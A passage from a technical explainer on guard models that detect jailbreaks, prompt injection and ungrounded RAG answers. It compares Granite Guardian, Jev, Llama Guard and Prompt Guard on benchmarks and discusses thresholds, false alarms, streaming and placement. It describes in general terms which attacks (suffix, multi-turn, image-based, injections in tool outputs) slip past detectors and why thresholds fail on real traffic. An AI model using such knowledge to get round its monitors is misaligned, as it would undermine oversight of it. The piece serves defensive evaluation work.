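| Correct answer | She is American | None |
| Off-topic answer | She has lived in Britain for more than 30 years | Answer relevance |
| Wrong answer | She is British | Groundedness |
| Unrelated question | What is the name of Peggy Seeger's father? | Context relevance |

The off-topic answer is fully grounded, so the model has to learn to distinguish groundedness from answer relevance. The unrelated question is about a person mentioned in the documents, so the model can't judge context relevance by matching names alone.

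The wrong answers are less varied because the language model had to build them from material in the document. They include errors like the false date in the Warhol example, but not outside facts like the remark about the Tokyo Olympics. Padhi and colleagues also used two entailment datasets, MNLI and SNLI, which may fill this gap because their "neutral" examples contain claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

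The model also wrote these errors on purpose, and Chen and colleagues found that deliberate errors can be much easier to detect than natural ones. Good results on IBM's synthetic examples would therefore be weak evidence that a guard model can detect hallucinations in real RAG answers.

### How the model produces a score

Granite Guardian's verdict is a single word, but the model gives a probability to every token it could write at that point. Many guards compare the probability of one "unsafe" token with that of one "safe" token. Padhi and colleagues instead take the 20 most likely tokens and ignore capital letters and spaces. They add up the probabilities of all tokens that contain "yes" to get S_yes, and do the same with "no" to get S_no. The score is

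P(risk) = S_yes / (S_yes + S_no)

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.20 and "No" 0.30, and the remaining 0.10 goes to other words. S_yes is 0.60 and S_no is 0.30, so the score is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. If the guard compared only "Yes" with "No", the score would be 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57. With a threshold of 0.6, the guard would flag the text under the first calculation but not the second.

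A score of 0.67 doesn't mean that 67% of texts with that score are real failures. Jailbreaks are probably much rarer in live traffic than in the training data, and if so, the same score means a lower chance of a jailbreak in live traffic.

IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* treats scores from 0.4 to 0.7 as medium risk, which may need human review, and scores from 0.8 to 1.0 as high risk, which the system should flag or restrict. Under this guidance, a person might review the text that scored 0.67, whereas a system using the 0.5 threshold from Padhi and colleagues' tests would flag it.

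### Results for the first release

On a combined set of harmful and harmless prompts and responses, the larger Granite Guardian had an AUC of 0.871. The best Llama Guard model had 0.841. The advantage was less consistent when Padhi and colleagues limited false alarms:

| Model | AUC | Recall at 10% false positives | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 8B | 0.871 | 67.6% | 29.0% | 7.2% |
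| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 0.841 | 66.0% | 23.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.826 | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 2B | 0.782 | 50.4% | 18.5% | 2.1% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, Llama Guard 3 caught slightly more harmful items than Granite Guardian, and every model missed about two-thirds or more of them. These figures cover harmful content in general, so they don't measure how well the models detect jailbreaks.

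For groundedness, Padhi and colleagues used nine of the datasets in the TRUE benchmark. They compared Granite Guardian with three detectors trained only for this task:

| Detector | Parameters | Average AUC | AUC on MNBM (summaries) | AUC on Q² (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.870 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 8B | 8 billion | 0.854 | 0.719 | 0.913 |
| WeCheck | 0.4 billion | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.840 |
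| T5 trained on ANLI | 11 billion | 0.815 | 0.779 | 0.727 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 2B | 2 billion | 0.800 | 0.712 | 0.874 |

Coming within 0.02 of a specialist is a good result for a general guard. But WeCheck did almost as well with about a twentieth of the parameters, so a developer who needs only a groundedness check gains little from Granite Guardian's extra size. Granite Guardian's results were also uneven. It had the highest AUC on three datasets, two of them dialogue sets, but on BEGIN, another dialogue set, its AUC of 0.781 was lower than the score from counting shared words.

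The evidence on jailbreaks is much more limited. With the jailbreaking definition, Granite Guardian caught every jailbreak prompt in the part of ToxicChat that Padhi and colleagues used, a recall of 1.0. They don't report how many harmless prompts it flagged under the same definition, and a guard that flagged every prompt would also have a recall of 1.0.

ToxicChat's test half has only about 90 jailbreaks, so a guard that missed 3% of such prompts would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all. The result is also weak evidence about newer attacks, such as the multi-turn ones that defeated most guards in Wang and colleagues' test.

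The version of the paper that Padhi and colleagues presented at a conference in April 2025 reports the same results for harmful content and groundedness but gives no jailbreak score.

### Later versions

IBM has since changed both the model and its template. Version 3.2 includes a model with five billion parameters, made by removing redundant layers from the larger one. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the smaller model is 1.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy. Version 3.3 can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

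IBM released version 4.1, with eight billion parameters, in April 2026. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page from the maker of a tool for running models locally, compares it with version 3.3:

| Test | Measure | Version 3.3 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Errors in calls to software tools | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Several instructions at once (IFEval) | Balanced accuracy | 0.458 | 0.844 |
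| Instructions (InfoBench, GPT-4 labels) | Balanced accuracy | 0.585 | 0.726 |
| Instructions (InfoBench, human labels) | Balanced accuracy | 0.535 | 0.706 |

The largest gains are in judging whether a response follows given instructions, which matters for custom criteria such as length limits. Version 3.3 did worse than guessing on one of these tests. Safety performance fell slightly, although the model card *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* describes safety and groundedness as "maintained".

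Granite Guardian 4.1 had an average balanced accuracy of 0.760 on LLM-AggreFact, or 0.764 with reasoning. In Bergeron and colleagues' test, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 0.774, and HalluGuard, which is half the size of Granite Guardian, scored 0.757. The figures come from separate tests, so a one-point difference means little, but they suggest that a general guard can score close to the specialists without surpassing them.

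Reasoning made almost no difference to Granite Guardian's accuracy, but HalluGuard lost about eight points without it. A developer might still turn reasoning on to get an explanation, as in the Warhol example, where the model marked the false date.

Ollama's page gives no separate figure for jailbreaks either. The safety score combines several kinds of harm, so version 4.1 could have become better or worse at detecting jailbreaks without much change in that score.

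Version 4.1 seems to be the latest guard model in the family. IBM still offered it on its model page in late August 2026, the month it announced newer language models in IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*.

### What GuardBench tested

GuardBench is a more independent comparison because researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built it. It has 40 datasets, five of them new, and covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research reported in 2025 that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85% or 86%, while the guards from NVIDIA and Meta in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%.

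IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English, so its results in other languages are encouraging. IBM still warns in its documentation for version 3.3 that it has trained and tested the model only on English.

IBM Research describes GuardBench as a test of harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreaks, but *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a comparison of guard models on harm datasets. The overall scores IBM quotes don't separate jailbreaks from other harmful prompts or provide evidence about groundedness.

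The ranking is also old. The top three models were versions 3.1, 3.0 and 3.2, in that order. IBM's page *Granite trust, safety and security* promotes version 4.1 and cites the six top-ten places, but those places went to earlier versions.

### Jev, a general-purpose judge

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, can answer many questions about one text in a single call. It returns a probability for each answer instead of writing a reply. TypeSafe trained it to give calibrated probabilities, so about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 should be real failures.

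Guo and colleagues tested Jev on ten kinds of failure, without giving it labelled examples. For each test set, they wrote a generic question from a fixed template, such as whether a response exhibits a named behaviour, and targeted questions that could include detailed definitions, criteria and examples. They picked the best targeted approach on half of each test set and measured its AUC on the other half, so that a lucky choice of wording would not inflate the result.

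| Failure | Usable test sets | Median AUC, generic yes-or-no question | Median AUC, best form of the generic question | Median AUC, targeted question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 0.965 | 0.972 | 0.963 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 0.823 | 0.842 | 0.867 |
| All ten failures | 38 | 0.886 | 0.903 | 0.911 |

Targeted questions seem to help with hallucination but not with jailbreaks. The last row overstates the overall benefit because Guo and colleagues couldn't use the generic question on every test set. On the sets that allowed a direct comparison, the best targeted approach beat the best form of the generic question by a median of only 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.004 to 0.015), so there may be no real gain.

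Guo and colleagues found that more detail adds little once a question names the behaviour to detect. The generic question already does this. For jailbreaks, the behaviour is "substantive help with the harmful request". The finding therefore doesn't mean that one vague question is enough for every failure.

The jailbreak figures also measure a different task from that of most jailbreak detectors, which is to recognise jailbreak prompts. Jev instead classified whether replies from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, complied with a harmful request. The question given to Jev also identified the harmful request itself, which a guard in live use might receive only in disguised form. Adding the attack prompt to Jev's input changed the AUC by at most 0.002.

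The hallucination figures are also only partly about RAG. In three of the six test sets, a small Llama model decided whether a claim was supported, and Jev had to spot the wrong decisions. AUC ranged from 0.617 on one set to 0.976 on another with the generic question. Both sets were very unbalanced, with only nine supported cases in the first and 12 failures in the second, so neither figure is precise.

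On human-labelled replies from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, Jev agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o mini did, scoring 0.809 against 0.811 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On replies from GPT-3.5, Jev scored only 0.668, against 0.790 for GPT-4o mini, so a judge that does well overall can still be weaker on replies from one model.

A developer can't rely on the same threshold everywhere. On a typical test set, Jev's average probability differed from the true share of failures by 0.125. Choosing a threshold from ten labelled examples raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, but it lowered F1 by 0.025 on sets with more reliable labels.

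Jev's main advantage is cost. Running it on 19 of the test sets cost $0.30, compared with $18.96 for the language-model judges that normally score them. Calls contained an average of 11.4 questions and took a median of 0.31 seconds. Jev could check an answer for harm, groundedness and relevance in one call, while Granite Guardian needs three. Checking the prompt for a jailbreak before the model answers would still take a separate call.

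Guo and colleagues tested no guard model other than Jev, so their results don't show how it compares with Granite Guardian. TypeSafe lists adversarial content among Jev's known weaknesses, a concern for jailbreak detection. Developers can download Granite Guardian and run it on their own computers. Guo and colleagues used Jev through TypeSafe's online service.

### Do the two failures have a common cause?

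If jailbreaks and hallucinations had the same cause, a single guard might learn a sign that they share. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* that the two failures do share a cause. They studied LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two open models that answer questions about images and text.

They describe a jailbreak as a search for an input *x* that makes a harmful answer y* more likely. The search lowers the loss

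L_jailbreak = −log P(y* | x)

They describe a hallucination as a fault in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences each part of the output. Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that output token *i* gives to input token *j*. The loss is low when most of the attention goes to a chosen input token *t*:

L_hallucination = Σᵢ (−log Aᵢₜ + λ Σⱼ log Aᵢⱼ), where *j* covers every input token except *t*

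Jin and colleagues argue mathematically that both losses approach the same value as the model concentrates on its target. They also argue that the losses' gradients, which point towards the steepest increase in each loss, have similar directions. But the first argument assumes that λ approaches zero and the second assumes that λ is large, so they don't apply to the same loss at the same time.

The researchers adjusted inputs for 50 commonsense questions over 80 steps, and both losses fell. This is weak evidence because the adjustments were designed to lower the losses. Losses for unrelated tasks can also fall together when a model puts more and more weight on one target.

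The gradients are more informative. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.93 in the reported tests. But the hallucination loss measures attention to a position the researchers chose, not whether an answer is false.

Experiments that test whether a remedy for one failure also reduces the other provide better evidence. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5. HallusionBench is a set of questions about images, and FigStep is a jailbreak attack that uses images.

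| Remedy | Designed for | Correct answers on HallusionBench | Attack success rate with FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 34.8% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

All four remedies helped with both problems, and the results for MiniGPT-4 were similar. These effects are large, but the two problems could plausibly still have different causes. Both tests depend on how the model handles images, so a remedy that changes this could affect both results. Jin and colleagues also don't report how many harmless requests the models refused with each remedy.

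The experiments don't measure whether answers are grounded in retrieved documents. A model can misjudge the length of a line in a picture without contradicting any document. The remedies change the answering model's instructions or how it generates text, rather than adding a separate guard.

Even if jailbreaks and hallucinations had a common cause inside the answering model, that might not help a guard that reads only text, because the two checks look for different things in different text. A more relevant experiment would be to train a guard only on jailbreaks and test whether it became better at judging groundedness. Jin and colleagues didn't try this, so their work gives little reason to expect that one guard will do both jobs well.

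### One model or several specialists

A single guard is easier to maintain because the developer has one model to install and update, one template and one kind of score. Adding a check may take only a new definition, whereas a specialist guard would need new training data. This is most useful for a company that wants many checks, including some it defines itself.

Using one guard model for both failures doesn't necessarily save memory. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Granite Guardian needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights. The seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck and the first Prompt Guard together need about 14.6 gigabytes, because Prompt Guard has only 278 million parameters in total. WeCheck and Prompt Guard together need about 1.4 gigabytes. This smaller pair would also need much less compute to run, but it couldn't generate explanations for its verdicts or accept custom definitions.

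A single guard model can be harder to update. If a new kind of jailbreak appears, the developer can retrain a separate jailbreak detector without affecting the groundedness detector. Retraining Granite Guardian could change its verdicts on every task, so the developer would have to retest it on all of them. IBM also offers adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adjust the model for a particular task. These may avoid some of the problem.

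Tasks can interfere with each other during training because they share the same weights. Padhi and colleagues balanced their data across risks, which should keep one task from dominating. Version 4.1's lower safety score and much higher scores on custom criteria are consistent with interference. But IBM also changed the underlying language model and the prompt format, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the score changes.

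MiniCheck's small lead over Granite Guardian can't settle the question either, since the two differ in their base models and training data as well as in the number of tasks. A fair test would train three copies of one language model, one on jailbreaks, one on groundedness and one on both, using the same examples for each task. None of the published Granite Guardian results include such a comparison. The existing results show that any loss on groundedness is probably modest, but there is too little data to judge the loss on jailbreaks.

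A single guard can also have the same weakness in several checks. If it handles a language poorly, for example, it may miss both jailbreaks and unsupported answers in that language. Text planted in a retrieved document might cause errors in both the context and groundedness checks. IBM warns that adversarial attacks can cause Granite Guardian to behave unexpectedly.

Shared errors matter most when one check is meant to catch what another missed. Suppose one guard misses 10% of successful jailbreaks at the prompt, and a different guard misses 20% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, only 2% of the attacks get past both. If one model performs both checks and misses the same attacks each time, as many as 10% could get through. Llama Guard 4 may have had this problem in Chang and colleagues' test, where its response check caught few of the attacks missed at the prompt.

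Two guard models may still make many of the same errors, since developers often train guards on the same public datasets. A developer can measure the overlap by running both models on the same labelled attacks. If Granite Guardian catches many of the jailbreaks that a small specialist misses, it may be worth using for a second check on the answer as well as for groundedness. If it misses mostly the same ones, a different model would be better for the second check.

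## Thresholds, false alarms and placement in a live system

Most test sets contain a much larger share of failures than live traffic does. A guard model that scores well in tests can therefore raise mostly false alarms in deployment.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 900 jailbreaks and 9,990 harmless prompts. Its precision is about 8%, or about 11 false alarms for every jailbreak it catches. If a person spent one minute on each flagged prompt, the review would take about 180 hours.

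In general, if *p* is the share of items that are failures, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate,

precision = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

Better recall hardly improves precision when *p* is this small. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 jailbreaks would have a precision of only 9%. The original detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct.

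Unsupported answers are more common than jailbreaks, but the detectors for them make more mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, and a detector catches 80% of them and passes 72% of the supported answers. Its balanced accuracy is 0.76, close to what MiniCheck, HalluGuard and Granite Guardian achieve on single claims. It flags 40 unsupported answers and 266 supported ones, so its precision is 13%.

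This detector is still useful, because only 10 of the 694 answers it passes (1.4%) are unsupported, compared with 5% without the detector. But a system that blocked every flagged answer would withhold more than a quarter of the supported ones.

### Thresholds that don't carry over to real users

A developer can try to limit false alarms by choosing the threshold from a sample of harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC*, a November 2026 paper, tests whether the limit still holds when the prompts come from real users. It writes the threshold as

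τ_α(R, C) = Q₁₋α({s(x; R) : x ∈ C})

C is the sample of harmless prompts, and α is the developer's target false-positive rate. R is the set of reference examples that the detector compares prompts with or learns from, and s(x; R) is the score of prompt *x*. Q₁₋α is the value with a fraction 1 − α of the scores at or below it. With 200 harmless prompts and α = 5%, about ten score above the threshold.

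The researchers tested four detectors that read the answering model's internal states, so none of them is a separate guard model. MTK compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples, layer by layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations of the same examples. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and HiddenDetect analyses the model's hidden states. For comparison, they also tested a perplexity filter, which looks for unusual text.

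They tested these detectors with four open models against twelve families of published jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes, translated requests and persuasion. They set each threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat. They later reset the thresholds using about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The last two columns show the average share of jailbreaks caught with Llama 2 as the answering model.

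| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold, four models | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 12.2% to 17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

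MTK therefore raised two to five times as many false alarms as intended. Resetting its threshold lowered its false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but also reduced the share of jailbreaks it caught, from 96.5% to 57% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3.

A sample of 200 prompts gives only a rough threshold, but the researchers calculate that chance would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, and most of the results exceed that. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when they set its threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, so the kind of prompt matters more than the number. Dolly prompts are also among the harmless examples that MTK and the linear probe use as reference data, so these detectors give them unusually low scores. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because GradSafe and the perplexity filter also exceeded 5% with all four models.

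Detection rates differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. With Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on one suffix attack but caught only 0.2% of its prompts at the reset threshold. With Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of the same attack's prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the attack's scores were just below the threshold. The perplexity filter caught all of these prompts on three of the four models, so a weak detector can still catch attacks that a stronger one misses.

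When the researchers lowered the target to 1% false positives, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts were jailbreaks, a detector with 41.6% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be right about 4% of the prompts it flagged.

When a detector misses an attack, a developer might try adding examples of it. The researchers did this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling the suffix attack, then resetting the threshold. With Llama 3, MTK's recall on that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average recall on the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, recall on the suffix attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average on the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A detector updated for a new attack therefore needs to be retested on the old ones.

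### The same problem in separate guards

The perplexity filter is some evidence that detectors that look only at text have the same problem, but few developers would rely on the filter alone. Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate of Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic, but that rate doesn't separate false alarms from correct refusals. The nearest equivalent for separate guard models is about prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

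In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on text that AI agents receive from software tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present, so every flag was a false alarm. For comparison, Liu also used ordinary text from software documentation, business emails and web pages.

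| Detector | False positives, ordinary text | False positives, AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks stopped | False positives, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible score. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, it caught 92.1% of prompt injections and flagged only 0.3% of harmless inputs. A developer who had read only that result would expect almost no false alarms. Some of the difference in false-positive rates comes from formatting. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

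Recall also varied widely between benchmarks. With the false positive rate held at 1%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of injections in AgentDojo and 57.9% in τ-bench, but 10.4% in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code. PIGuard, which was trained on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, caught 95.1% in that benchmark and 2.1% in AgentDojo.

Liu measured false alarms at each detector's default threshold and so did not test calibration. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) did, using a guard that compares texts by similarity. Its threshold produced no alarms on 192 harmless calibration items for either of two models, Luna and Sol. On 192 new items for each model, with different request templates and source formats, the guard flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's. Either change could explain the increase, because the templates and formats changed together. For Luna, the stricter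 threshold also reduced the number of real failures the guard caught from 11 of 19 to one.

Developers can measure false alarms on their own traffic before a guard blocks anyone. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" in which the guard reports what it flags but takes no action. Microsoft has a similar "annotate" setting.

Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.1%, only about ten of 10,000 harmless prompts score above the threshold. The logs will also contain some jailbreaks. If the developer treats these as harmless, their high scores push the threshold up and the guard misses more attacks. Someone therefore has to read the highest-scoring prompts and remove the attacks.

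### Where to put each check

A guard in front of the answering model can stop a jailbreak before it has any effect. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. A language model grades how malicious a prompt is on a numerical scale, such as 0 to 9, and separately how benign it is. The system combines the two grades into one score. If the score is above the threshold, the user gets a fixed message and the answering model never runs.

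Harmless users also wait for this check, although most of the defences Wang and colleagues timed added at most half a second. A developer can hide much of the delay by starting the guard and the answering model together and holding back the answer until the guard finishes. This wastes compute when the guard blocks a request. A large guard may still be too slow to run on every request, and IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks.

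A check on the prompt can also miss the earlier conversation. Microsoft says the safety system in its chat interface checks only the latest user message for harmful content and prompt attacks. A jailbreak spread over several harmless-looking messages could pass.

If a check after retrieval finds that the documents are irrelevant, the system can search again before it generates an answer. This is also when to look for planted instructions, but developers can easily leave out that check by accident. In Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, text that a developer labels only as a grounding source gets the groundedness check but skips all the others, including prompt-attack detection. The developer has to add a second label to run both groundedness and prompt-attack checks.

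### Answers that the user is already reading

A groundedness check needs an answer to read, but many chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. Holding the answer back until the guard has checked all of it removes the benefit of streaming, but otherwise the user may read an unsupported claim before the guard finds it.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a trade-off between two modes. By default, the system holds back each piece of the answer until the guard has checked it, which adds some delay. In the other mode, it sends text without waiting for the check. Microsoft has also offered an asynchronous filter, which returns text immediately.

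The size of the pieces determines how often the guard runs. For Amazon's agents, it runs after every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. A 5,000-character answer would need 100 checks at this setting, but only five with pieces of 1,000 characters.

Checking text in small pieces works better for finding obscenities than for checking groundedness. In the museum example, the false sentence was "Adult tickets cost £12, and anyone under 18 enters free." Its first 50 characters end at "enters", so a guard given only those characters would miss the false claim. Checking whole sentences would avoid this, but a sentence can depend on an earlier one.

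Amazon's relevance check treats an answer as relevant if any piece of it is relevant, so it can't mark an answer as irrelevant until the last piece has arrived. AWS warns that a user may see an entire irrelevant answer before the system marks it.

A late correction to an unsupported claim still helps the user, but a late flag on dangerous instructions is much less useful because the attacker can copy the text as it appears. A developer could therefore hold back text until it passes the harm check and let the groundedness check run slightly behind, with a visible correction if it finds an error. In medicine or finance, where a user might act on the first version, it is safer to hold back the full answer until it has been checked.

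### What to do after a flag

A suspected jailbreak calls for a different response from an unsupported answer because the user may be trying to misuse the system. Regenerating the answer wouldn't help, since the attack would still be in the model's input, and explaining the flag in detail could help the attacker write a better prompt. The usual choices are to block the prompt with a short message or send it to a person for review.

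At 8% precision, wrongly blocking a single message is tolerable, but closing accounts automatically would punish about 11 innocent users for every attacker, if each flag came from a different user. Microsoft advises developers with too many false positives to switch from blocking to annotating, review which attack types cause the flags, and consider exempting trusted sources from document scanning. Exemptions are risky where outsiders can write part of the content. In Liu's τ-bench test, for example, the attacks were in product names, which marketplace sellers write.

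With an unsupported answer, the user has usually asked a fair question and still needs a reply. The system has several options:

- It can generate another answer, with a stricter instruction to use only the documents.
- It can remove or correct the unsupported claim.
- It can show the relevant passage beside each claim so that the user can check it.
- It can say that the documents don't answer the question.

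Generating a second answer can make up for many false alarms. In the example with 1,000 answers, the detector flagged 306. Suppose the model answers those questions again, 5% of the new answers are unsupported, and the detector has the same error rates. It passes 212 of them, so users receive 906 answers instead of 694, and 1.4% of the 906 are still unsupported. The gain may be smaller in practice, because flagged questions are probably harder than average and a detector that wrongly flagged one good answer may well flag a similar one.

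Microsoft's correction feature, for example, changes a patient's name in a summary from Kevin to Jane if the name in the source is Jane. With the error rates above, 87% of the answers sent for correction would not have needed it. Rewriting these answers does little harm if they stay accurate, but a developer should check that they do by testing the feature on supported answers as well as on errors.

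### Several detectors at once

Each extra check adds false alarms. If a system stops whenever any check flags something, and the checks make independent errors with false-positive rates f₁ to fₙ, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Suppose a RAG system's checks have false-positive rates of 1% each for jailbreaks, planted instructions and harmful responses, 5% for groundedness and 3% for answer relevance. If the errors are independent, the system would interrupt 10.6% of good requests. Otherwise, the rate could be anywhere from 5% (if the groundedness check flags every good request the others flag) to 11% (if no two checks flag the same one).

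False alarms also add up over time. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of messages would interrupt 18% of harmless 20-message conversations if its errors were independent. In Liu's figures, ProtectAI v2 had a false-positive rate of 30.1% per tool output on AgentDojo, where tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs. Independent errors at that rate should stop about 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that ProtectAI v2 would have stopped.

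A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking a prompt only when two detectors both flag it. If the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is paired with a second one that has the same rates, and their errors are independent, both flag 810 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and only about 100 harmless prompts, for a precision of 89%. But both detectors may wrongly flag the same harmless role-play. If the second detector repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, precision drops to 45%. The second detector needs to run only on prompts that the first one flags, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers.

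### What Microsoft and Amazon offer

Microsoft and Amazon both sell jailbreak detection and groundedness detection as separate checks. Amazon's prompt-attack detection is one of the policies in Bedrock Guardrails. The Microsoft limits below come from *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, and Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* also lists the prompt-attack languages. The Amazon limits come from AWS.

| | Microsoft Prompt Shields | Microsoft groundedness detection | Amazon contextual grounding check |
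|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Jailbreaks and planted instructions | Unsupported answers | Unsupported and irrelevant answers |
| Maximum source length | Five documents, 10,000 characters in total | 55,000 characters | 100,000 characters |
| Other length limits | Prompt: 10,000 characters | Answer and question: 7,500 characters | Answer: 5,000 characters; question: 1,000 |
| Languages | Trained and tested on eight | English | English, French and Spanish in the Classic tier; more in Standard |

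These limits can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. If a system retrieves 50,000 characters of documents, Microsoft can check an answer against all of them in one request but needs at least five to scan them for planted instructions. The longest contexts in TRIVIA+ are 94,000 characters, which would fit Amazon's limit but not Microsoft's.

Microsoft still labels groundedness detection a preview, and an older version of its documentation lists the check as off by default. The check has a fast mode that gives only a verdict and a reasoning mode, which Microsoft recommends for development and debugging, that also explains the verdict. The standard paid tier allows 50 groundedness requests per second, compared with an average of 100 for Prompt Shields, so a very busy service would have to ask for a higher limit or check only some of its answers.

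AWS suggests starting with a minimum score of 0.7 for both grounding and relevance when using the Standard tier for conversation and reasoning. A developer building a chatbot has to switch from the default Classic tier, which doesn't support conversational uses. The two tiers can score the same answer differently, and AWS advises developers to retest their thresholds after switching. If a developer updates a guardrail and leaves out the tier setting, AWS resets the tier to Classic, and the old threshold then applies to scores on a different scale.

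Language support can also leave a product with only one of the two checks. Microsoft has tested Prompt Shields in German but has optimised its groundedness detection only for English. Groundedness detection still accepts German text, so the developer of a German customer-service bot could get verdicts without any warning that they may be less reliable.
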